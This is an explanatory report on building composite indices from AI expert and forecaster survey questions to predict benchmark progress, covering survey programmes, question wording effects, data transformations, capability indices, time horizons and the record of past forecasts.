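# Composite indices built from expert survey questions for forecasting AI progress

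## What a survey index is and what it can predict

Since 2016, several research groups have asked AI researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public how fast AI will advance. Their questions range from the year machines will do every human job to the best score on a particular test at the end of next year. A composite index combines the answers to several such questions into one number, which is meant to predict later AI progress better than any single question does. Economists similarly combine households' answers about their own finances and the wider economy into a consumer confidence index, then compare it with later spending.

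Composite survey indices are largely untried as a way to forecast AI progress. Surveys of AI experts exist, as do long records of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But no published study appears to have fitted a composite index to AI survey data and then checked it against later benchmark results. The idea therefore has to be judged from the record of single questions and pooled forecasts about AI, and from how composite measures have performed in other fields.

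A survey item is one question together with the answers people gave to it. Some items are direct questions, which are about the exact outcome the analyst wants to predict. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the institute asked its panel what time horizon AI models would reach by the end of that year. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, here 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the measurements, so anyone can score the answers once the year is over.

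An indirect item is about something other than the outcome being predicted and serves only as a clue to it. The best-known example concerns the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2032 presumably expects faster progress than one who answers 2090, and if that expectation has any basis, the answer carries some information about next year's benchmark scores. Whether an item is direct depends on the outcome. The question about METR's time horizon is direct for predicting time horizons but indirect for predicting scores in mathematics.

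To build a composite index, the analyst first puts the items on a common scale, since one answer may be a year and another a percentage. The usual step is to subtract the average answer and divide by the standard deviation, and to reverse the sign where necessary so that a higher value always means faster expected progress. The index is then a weighted sum:

index = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

where each z is a rescaled answer, each w its weight, and k the number of items. Suppose a respondent places HLMI one standard deviation earlier than average, expects AI's effect on society to be half a standard deviation larger than average, and gives an average answer on whether AI will speed up research. With equal weights of one third, this person's index value is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The analyst can also let past data set the weights. Partial least squares, for example, gives more weight to items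 that vary more strongly together with the outcome. That requires a supply of past outcomes, which is where the difficulty with AI begins.

A capability index is different from a survey index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each AI model one score, which Epoch estimates from many benchmarks without using survey answers. This score is one of the outcomes that a survey index might be used to predict.

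### Combining people and combining items

Most aggregate forecasts combine different people's answers to the same question, but not answers to different questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which covers a yearly forecasting survey, uses the simplest method. Each person gives a median prediction for a question, and the aggregate is the median of those predictions. Grace and colleagues use a more elaborate method for questions about timing. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a gamma distribution (a skewed curve over the years ahead) to each person's three points, then average the curves across respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats the fitting and the averaging as separate steps and points out that both require judgement.

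Survey responses can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. Taking the median of a column combines different people's answers to one question. An index is a weighted sum along a row, which combines one person's answers into a single number. An analyst who wants one number for the whole survey has to combine both people and questions, and the order can matter. Both orders give the same result if everyone answers every question and the analyst uses plain averages to combine people, but the results can differ if the analyst uses medians or some answers are missing.

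The two operations also remove different errors. Combining people's answers cancels out individual quirks, such as one researcher's unusual optimism, while combining items cancels out the quirks of particular questions, such as an ambiguous phrase that leads people to give later dates. Neither removes shared error, which nearly all respondents make in the same direction. If almost everyone underestimates the pace of AI progress, the error affects nearly all respondents' answers, probably on most of the questions.

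### The four main survey programmes

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the oldest series, which surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves (rounds) of the survey.

| Wave | When researchers answered | Venues where they had published | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 |
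| 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | October 5 to 24, 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six | 1,580 |

The Hungarian news outlet Portfolio (2026) reports that, for the latest wave, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

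The items are mostly about dates and probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, includes questions on the full automation of labour, on whether progress was faster in the first or second half of a respondent's career, and on whether the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. By 2023 the survey also included questions about when each of 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website, would become feasible for AI. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities.

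The main difficulty in building an index from this survey is that no respondent answers every question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that most questions go to a random 5–50% of respondents, so that the survey can cover more topics without becoming longer. This doesn't distort the median for a single question, because each group is a random sample of all respondents, but it leaves large gaps in the table of answers by respondent and question. In 2023 each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks. If each set of four was an independent random draw, about 0.8% of the 2,778 respondents saw any given pair of tasks, so a correlation between forecasts for two tasks would be based on about 22 people.

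The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in these risks, and the others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved, only some of them about AI.

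The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who receive a survey each month. The institute lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy, and adds 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The questions are broader than those of AI Impacts and are usually about a number that someone will eventually publish, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, the electricity that AI consumes, or the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. When a question calls for a quantity, panelists often give a 25th and a 75th percentile along with a median, so an index could include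 their uncertainty as well as their expectations.

The fourth programme has the most direct questions. Each year AI Digest and AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, invite people to predict measures of AI at the end of the coming year, including benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. AI Futures Project ranked 413 forecasters for 2025, 138 of whom answered before OpenAI's o3 model appeared and 275 afterwards. The forecasters also give a date for human-level machine intelligence, defined here as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. AI Impacts' definition covers all tasks and adds a condition about cost, so an analyst cannot simply pool the two sets of dates as one item.

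### Three ways of fitting an index

Fitting an index means choosing items and weights so that the index tracks an outcome across a set of cases. The cases can be respondents, waves or benchmarks, and the choice of cases determines what the index can predict.

Predictive validity is the correlation between a measure and an outcome observed later, so both must vary. An index's predictive validity therefore can't be calculated across respondents who all forecast the same outcome, however many there are. For example, if the best score on some benchmark at the end of 2025 was 72%, it was 72% for all 413 forecasters. Weighting the items differently would not solve this, because it would change the index and leave the outcome constant.

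Respondents differ in what they forecast and in how far their forecasts missed, and an index across respondents can predict either. An index that predicts forecasts shows how opinions correlate, such as whether people who expect HLMI early also expect high benchmark scores. Forecasters disagree substantially. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts to differences between forecasters. An index that predicts errors identifies the people whose forecasts deserve more weight. AI Futures Project tried a version of this with a single item, comparing forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the groups performed similarly. An index that did separate good forecasters from bad ones would be useful only for deciding how to weight their answers to direct questions.

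It would also be a mistake to use weights from this setting to forecast AI progress itself. Even if respondents with early HLMI dates give higher benchmark forecasts, benchmark scores may not rise faster after a year in which the median HLMI date moves earlier. A relationship between people's answers at one time can have the opposite sign from the relationship between years.

To study change over time, the analyst treats each survey wave as one case, computes an index value for it, say from the median answer to each item, and compares that value with how much a benchmark or a capability index rose in the following period. This comes closest to what most people would want from a survey index, which is a value that rises before progress speeds up. The AI Impacts series suits this purpose best because its questions have stayed almost identical from wave to wave. It has four waves, the first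 two six years apart and the later ones little more than a year apart, and the pool of invited researchers grew from two venues to six over that time. With only four data points, an index with three weights and a constant can fit the data exactly, whatever the answers were.

Another problem with this series is the delay in publication. AI Impacts gathered the latest answers in December 2024 and, as Portfolio notes, published them in September 2026, so nobody outside the project could have used the full results to forecast 2025.

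The other programmes add little here. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran once. AI Digest's survey has had two editions, for 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 outcomes are not yet known. LEAP should eventually add more, since the Forecasting Research Institute plans three years of surveys and intends to repeat many questions. By its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP had repeated only one, on how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The institute counts 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves that included the question, which gives an index two readings from the same people and so one change to measure.

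When the cases are benchmarks, the aim is to predict which scores will rise most over the same period. An analyst might take the median forecast for each benchmark, the spread between forecasters, and perhaps the typical forecaster's confidence, and look for the weights that best rank the actual gains. General questions, such as when HLMI will arrive, cannot help with this ranking because their median answer is the same for every benchmark. Similarly, a realised score cannot distinguish between respondents because it is the same for all of them. An index that compares benchmarks therefore cannot use broad expectations as clues, which is much of what makes a composite index attractive.

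There are few cases here as well. AI Digest's 2025 survey covered a handful of benchmarks, including Cybench (computer security), SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering). Even five benchmarks would provide very little data for estimating weights. The AI Impacts survey has a larger pool of 39 tasks, 32 of which appeared in identical form in 2022 and 2023. But the outcome for each task is the date it became feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, which somebody would have to judge task by task rather than read from a benchmark score. Combining benchmarks and years in one table gives more rows (five benchmarks over two years make ten), but the rows are far from independent because a strong year for AI models tends to lift most scores together.

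The thousands of respondents count as separate observations only for questions about the respondents themselves. For questions about AI progress, the sample is four survey waves or a handful of benchmarks. This small sample limits the design of a survey index for AI, including how many items it can hold and whether their weights can be estimated from data rather than set by judgement.

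## Choosing the questions and the outcome

Small differences in wording can move the answers to a question about AI by decades. AI Impacts puts two versions of its question about human-level AI to different groups of respondents. One is about HLMI, which covers all tasks, and the other is about full automation of labour, when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, although one would expect the two dates to be close because occupations consist of tasks. For the December 2024 wave, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 and 2098.

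| Wave | 50% date, all tasks | Years ahead | 50% date, all occupations | Years ahead | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 4.1 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48. Both are large changes for a single year, but the two dates were 69 years apart in 2023. An analyst who compared the 2023 date for tasks with the 2024 date for occupations would conclude that researchers expected human-level AI 51 years later than before, when their answers to both questions had moved earlier.

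Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers on tasks and on occupations, but they list several possible causes. Before the question on all occupations, respondents consider four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Working through examples may make full automation seem harder. Only the question on tasks includes an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation", or estimate when employers will adopt the machines rather than when automation will be feasible.

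Between 2023 and 2024, the two dates in the table moved by very different amounts, 5 years and 18 years, but the remaining waits shrank by similar proportions. One fell from 24 years to 18, a drop of 25%, and the other from 93 to 74, a drop of 20%. The year before, the drops were 37% and 35%. The wording appears to multiply the wait by about four but leave the proportional change between waves largely the same. Two changes are thin evidence for a rule, but they suggest that an index comparing waves could use either question, as long as the wording stays the same and the analyst works with proportions.

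The answer format also affects the forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Adamczewski found the same pattern for retail sales jobs. A 50% chance of automation by 2043 was the median answer among people who gave probabilities, but later than about 85% of the answers from people who gave years. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate forecasts, and Grace and colleagues weight the two equally.

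Question format can distort an index computed person by person. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout the survey, so people in the fixed-years group tend to give later dates for everything. Answers about truck drivers, surgeons and HLMI will then correlate across respondents even if, within each group, people's opinions about the three are unrelated. A statistical method that extracts what the items have in common may mostly capture this effect of format. Subtracting each format group's average from its members' answers corrects the problem, because each person is then compared only with others who had the same format.

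A change in the mix of respondents can also look like a change in belief. Grace and colleagues report that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, a gap nearly as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023. A wave with more such respondents would give an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. They also report that the move from two publication venues to six in 2023 did not noticeably affect opinion, but an analyst should repeat that check for each new wave.

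Answers to broad and narrow questions can also shift by different amounts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while the 50% dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. An index built from the tasks would therefore have shown a much smaller change in expectations than HLMI alone. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, which left less room for a large shift. Answers to the general question may also reflect mood as well as judgement, since a respondent can revise a view about "every task" without reconsidering any particular task.

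### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In LEAP's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

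The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

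A panelist's answer may not show how likely they think rapid progress is. In an invented example, Anna is sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody will. If Ben reports the average of his two cases, he also answers 23%, although he thinks a dramatic outcome is much more likely than Anna does. If he reports the most likely result, he answers zero. An index that treats these answers as probabilities would give Ben the same score as Anna in the first case, and would record him as certain that progress won't be rapid in the second.

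Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended the use of probabilities, but specified that they were probabilities of which scenario would match best. He said the institute needed some way to reward good forecasts. A future vote of the panel will produce a number to score them against, which is useful because no statistical agency will announce which scenario came true. By December 2, 2025, the institute had changed both the report and the announcement, which now give the result as a forecast that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits much of this change to another critic, who writes as titotal.

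Bouchard's second complaint, which the correction does not address, was that the slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress and the question has no option below it. A panelist who expects AI to stagnate therefore has to favour the same scenario as one who expects steady improvement. The label "slow" may also lead everyone to think of a faster pace as normal. Murphy replied that the panel understood what "best matching" meant, that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. The missing lower option is still a problem for an index, because the question cannot distinguish between degrees of pessimism.

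The answers could still go into an index, since an item only has to vary with people's expectations of progress and need not be a probability. But the analyst should keep vote-share forecasts separate from probabilities and remember that each scenario combines several kinds of progress. A person might expect rapid progress in software and very little in household robotics, and only the software expectation would be of much use for forecasting next year's mathematics scores.

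### Turning answers into comparable numbers

An analyst needs to transform probabilities before averaging them with other items. An increase of one percentage point doubles the chance of an event if it starts at 1%, but barely changes it if it starts at 50%. Analysts usually convert a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the step from 1% to 2% is about 0.70 and the step from 50% to 51% is 0.04.

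AI surveys contain many answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which have no finite log odds. In Adamczewski's tables, the median probability that respondents gave for full automation of labour within ten years was 0%. An analyst can replace extreme answers with a limit (winsorising), but a 0% answer then has log odds of −4.6 if the limit is 1% and −6.9 if it is 0.1%. Adamczewski considers the choice of limit too subjective for a headline result. In an index it may be unavoidable, so an analyst should set the limit before looking at any outcomes and then check whether a different limit would change the conclusions.

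Log odds can also magnify the effects of wording. Bouchard cites a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, in which the median answer on human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events. The two answers differ by five percentage points but by 13.6 in log odds, enough to outweigh every other item in an index. If answers below 1% are counted as 1%, the difference shrinks to about 1.7. Murphy sees this as a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities, which is a good reason to leave such questions out of an index about the pace of progress.

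Answers given as a number of years can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, and a few respondents give enormous numbers. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, Adamczewski found a median wait of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. Taking the natural logarithm of the wait mostly solves this problem. A million years becomes 13.8 and 70 years becomes 4.2, so the longer wait still counts as later without dominating the average. The logarithm also turns the proportional changes between AI Impacts' survey waves into differences.

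The wait until a forecast date shrinks as time passes, even if opinions stay the same. If researchers had still given 2047 for HLMI in 2024, the wait would have fallen from 24 years to 23. It actually fell to 18 years, so the passage of time explains one year of the six-year drop. It explains nearly all of the drop between the 2016 and 2022 waves, because the 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2060.

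Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years did not give a date for a 50% chance, so the analyst has to fit a curve to their three answers and read the date from it. The gamma curve that AI Impacts uses has two parameters and often cannot pass through all three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, while the fitted curve was at 99.98%. He prefers a flexible curve that passes through every point, although switching to it makes little difference to the aggregate. In the worst fits, the gamma curve misses the 10% or the 90% point but never the 50% point, so the 50% date is the safest one to use as an item.

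The remaining steps are to reverse the items on which a higher number means slower progress, and to standardise. The following example, for a respondent who answered two of three questions, uses invented averages and standard deviations.

| Item | Answer | After transformation | Average and standard deviation of all respondents | Standardised, higher = faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI within ten years | 20% | −1.39 | −2.20 and 1.60 | +0.51 |
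| Wait until a 50% chance of HLMI | 18 years | 2.89 | 3.18 and 0.80 | +0.36 |
| Will AI speed up research? | no answer | – | – | – |

For the second item, (2.89 − 3.18) / 0.80 gives −0.36, which becomes 0.36 because a shorter wait means faster progress. The average of the two available values is 0.43. If the analyst instead filled the gap with the average answer, which is zero after standardising, the index would be (0.51 + 0.36 + 0) / 3 = 0.29. Filling gaps this way pulls the scores of people who skipped questions towards the middle, so the ranking of respondents can depend on which questions they happened to receive.

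AI Impacts randomly chooses which questions to leave out for each respondent, so averaging the available items does not bias the index, though it makes some people's values noisier than others'. Questions that respondents choose to skip are a bigger problem. People who skip a question on mathematics benchmarks may know less about them, and their answers would probably have differed from those of the people who replied.

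To compare waves, the analyst has to standardise them all with the same averages and standard deviations, taken from a single reference such as the first wave. If the analyst standardised each wave by its own average, every wave would average zero and the index could never rise or fall.

### One benchmark or a general index of capability

Choosing the outcome takes as much care as choosing the questions. A single benchmark is easy to understand and suits direct questions, because forecasters can predict its score and anyone can look up the result. But a laboratory may concentrate on one kind of task for a year, and the score then reflects that decision as well as the general pace of AI. Many benchmarks also come with little evidence about what they measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that only 53% came with any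 evidence that they measure what they claim to, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

A capability index spreads the risk over many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item-response theory, a set of methods that test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, each AI model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

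score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model with capability 3 should score about 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 27% on one of difficulty 4. The computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. No model needs a score on every benchmark. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, other models that share benchmarks with both can link them. Zhu notes that Ho and colleagues used this approach to place 179 models on one scale with 38 benchmarks.

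The capability index has arbitrary units, so a ten-point gain is meaningful only when compared with other gains. Because the method estimates everything together, new results can change the scores of older models. An analyst who tests a survey index should therefore save a dated copy of the capability index and not mix values from different editions.

All of this assumes that one number can describe what AI models can do. Zhu tested this assumption on a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Four of the benchmarks are proxies for paid work, among them GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had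 a score on every benchmark.

In one of two tests, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks rise and fall together in a way that the other eight do not share. A single factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, equal to the variation in 9.5 average benchmarks. A second factor accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, less than the 1.57 that random data of the same size could produce. By the rule Zhu had set in advance, the economic benchmarks therefore do not form a separate capability.

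In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors, which can distinguish models that are strong in different areas, explained 81%. The improvement is small, but the 95% interval for the reduction in squared error excludes zero. The three factors also predicted better for benchmarks outside the economic group. The plain average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but these generally fitted the economic scores less well.

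The results support using a general index as the outcome, because averaging many benchmarks loses only a little information about particular skills. However, Zhu's evidence concerns differences between models on one leaderboard, while most questions in AI surveys concern change over time. Two benchmarks can rank models almost identically in July 2026, and scores on them can still rise at different speeds over the following year.

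In the same study, about half of the variation in the dominant factor follows the models' release dates, so a high score partly reflects how new a model is. Any survey index that has risen since 2022 will correlate with the level of such a score, even if the respondents had no insight into AI progress. An analyst should therefore use the gain over a fixed period as the outcome, such as the rise in the best model score in the year after a survey.

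### Time horizons

A time horizon has the advantage of a unit that people understand. METR derives its horizons from 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the calculation and propose changes to it. In the version they use as a baseline, the log odds that model j succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes are

log odds of success = α_j − β log₂(t)

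where α_j is the model's ability and β is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. The log odds are zero at a 50% success rate, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = α_j / β. With α = 4 and β = 0.8, that gives 2⁵ = 32 minutes. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log odds of 1.39, and the horizon falls to about 10 minutes. LEAP's questions use the 80% horizon, while most discussion of METR's chart concerns the 50% one, so an analyst has to make sure that the survey item and the outcome refer to the same success rate.

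The human times are estimates. METR usually has about four attempts by engineers at each task and combines the times of the successful ones, but for 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's estimate because it lacks valid measurements. The equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the baseline and, without any new tests of AI models, moved some horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals.

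The flat region affects models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4, at about 4 minutes. GPT-4 came out in 2023, in the middle of AI Impacts' three most recent waves. An index fitted to the growth of time horizons over those years would count some fairly easy doublings as equal to the harder ones that followed. One solution is to use the ability α directly and give up the interpretation in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, almost match METR's published horizons, so METR's series may be a better measure of general software ability than of task length.

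The form of the question matters even for a single outcome like this one. In the spring of 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel two questions about it. The groups nearly agreed on the length that AI would reach by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. They disagreed widely on the year in which AI would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The public's medians imply one doubling in about eight months, followed by a decade for the next one and a half. Many respondents probably stayed close to the current value when they estimated a length and relied on a general sense of the distant future when they estimated a year, since few people can have such a path in mind. The question about the year separates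 respondents better, but it may do so by measuring a general attitude to AI.

### Ceilings and revisions

A benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models score close to 100%. Akhtar and colleagues, as summarised by Zhu, found that nearly half of a set of sixty benchmarks had reached this stage, and that older benchmarks were more likely to have done so. This is a serious obstacle for an index that compares survey waves, because a benchmark that was informative in 2022 may be too easy by 2026, while models in 2022 would have scored near zero on one hard enough to be informative in 2026.

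Log odds help with part of the problem. A rise from 95% to 98% is about as large in log odds (0.95) as a rise from 60% to 80% (0.98), though it looks much smaller in percentage points, because the first cuts failures by more than half and the second cuts them exactly in half. Very close to 100%, though, log odds magnify the effect of mistakes in the benchmark itself. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and the difference between 96% and 97% is mostly noise.

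Time horizons have a ceiling too, because METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that anyone can easily extend the range, and they see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty. A capability index stays useful for longer because its makers can add harder benchmarks as models approach the top scores on the old ones, but they need enough models tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

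Corrections to a benchmark also change the outcome. Suppose one has 50 problems, five of them with faulty answer keys, and the best model solves 27 of the 45 sound ones. Its score rises from 54% to 60% when the maintainers remove the faulty problems. A forecaster who predicted 59% was five points too high on the old version and one point too low on the new one. Such a correction could make an index look better or worse at predicting progress even though the AI models haven't changed.

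Comparing the order of the models before and after a revision doesn't reveal this kind of damage. Zhu gives the example of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks that models might have seen during training left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it changed the index's trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A buyer comparing models could ignore this revision, but it matters to an analyst forecasting the speed of progress, because the trend is what the analyst wants to predict.

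Revisions can also arrive while people are still answering. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to its chart on May 8, 2026, near the end of the LEAP survey, which opened on April 20. Panelists who replied after that could see a data point that earlier respondents could not, so the two groups' forecasts are not strictly comparable. The analyst needs the date of each response to separate them. Before the survey opens, the analyst also needs to decide which version of the benchmark will count, who will run the models, and what to do if the best score reaches the ceiling early.

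## What single survey questions have predicted so far

The simplest way to forecast next year's best score on a benchmark is to ask people for it and take the median of their answers. A composite index is worth building only if it forecasts better than that median. How hard this is depends on the errors in past direct forecasts. If some were too high and others too low, an index needs information about which error to expect. If nearly all were too low, simply adjusting the median upward may work as well as an index.

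### The first contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (problems from mathematics contests) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level), have since become standard examples. The other two tested whether models could recognize actions in videos and recognize what was shown in images altered to mislead them.

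The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual result was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on video and somewhat slower on altered images.

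The size of the MATH error depended heavily on timing. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been nearly six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that wider limits might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but that the MATH result would very probably have stayed above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without this limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's 2026 forecast.

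In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected slightly more progress than he did and performed slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. At one point in summer 2022 their MMLU median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

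Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. After the first year he believed, mostly on the basis of informal conversations, that typical machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. After the second he judged that the experts who had written down numerical forecasts had done better than the generalists. He suspects that experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people think harder when they have to give a number and can win some money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes such comparisons as a key input for deciding whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. His comparison covers two benchmarks in one year, though, and part of it relies on Metaculus forecasts for 2024 because the results were not yet in.

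One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's second review, suggested that Hypermind's display of current scores had drawn less informed forecasters towards low numbers. The same person had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Some of the best-informed people may be unable or unwilling to answer a direct question honestly, which limits any survey of AI experts.

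### The 2022 tournament and the value of a median

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in the same year as Steinhardt's second round. Its AI questions included some on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and one on the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes.

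| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' record is better than it first appears, because events with a probability of one in four happen often and these four are not independent. The same advances in language models helped with all of them. The superforecasters' average of about one in ten is harder to defend. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, which Steinhardt attributes to their failure to foresee Minerva. The experts may have done better only because they heard about Minerva in time.

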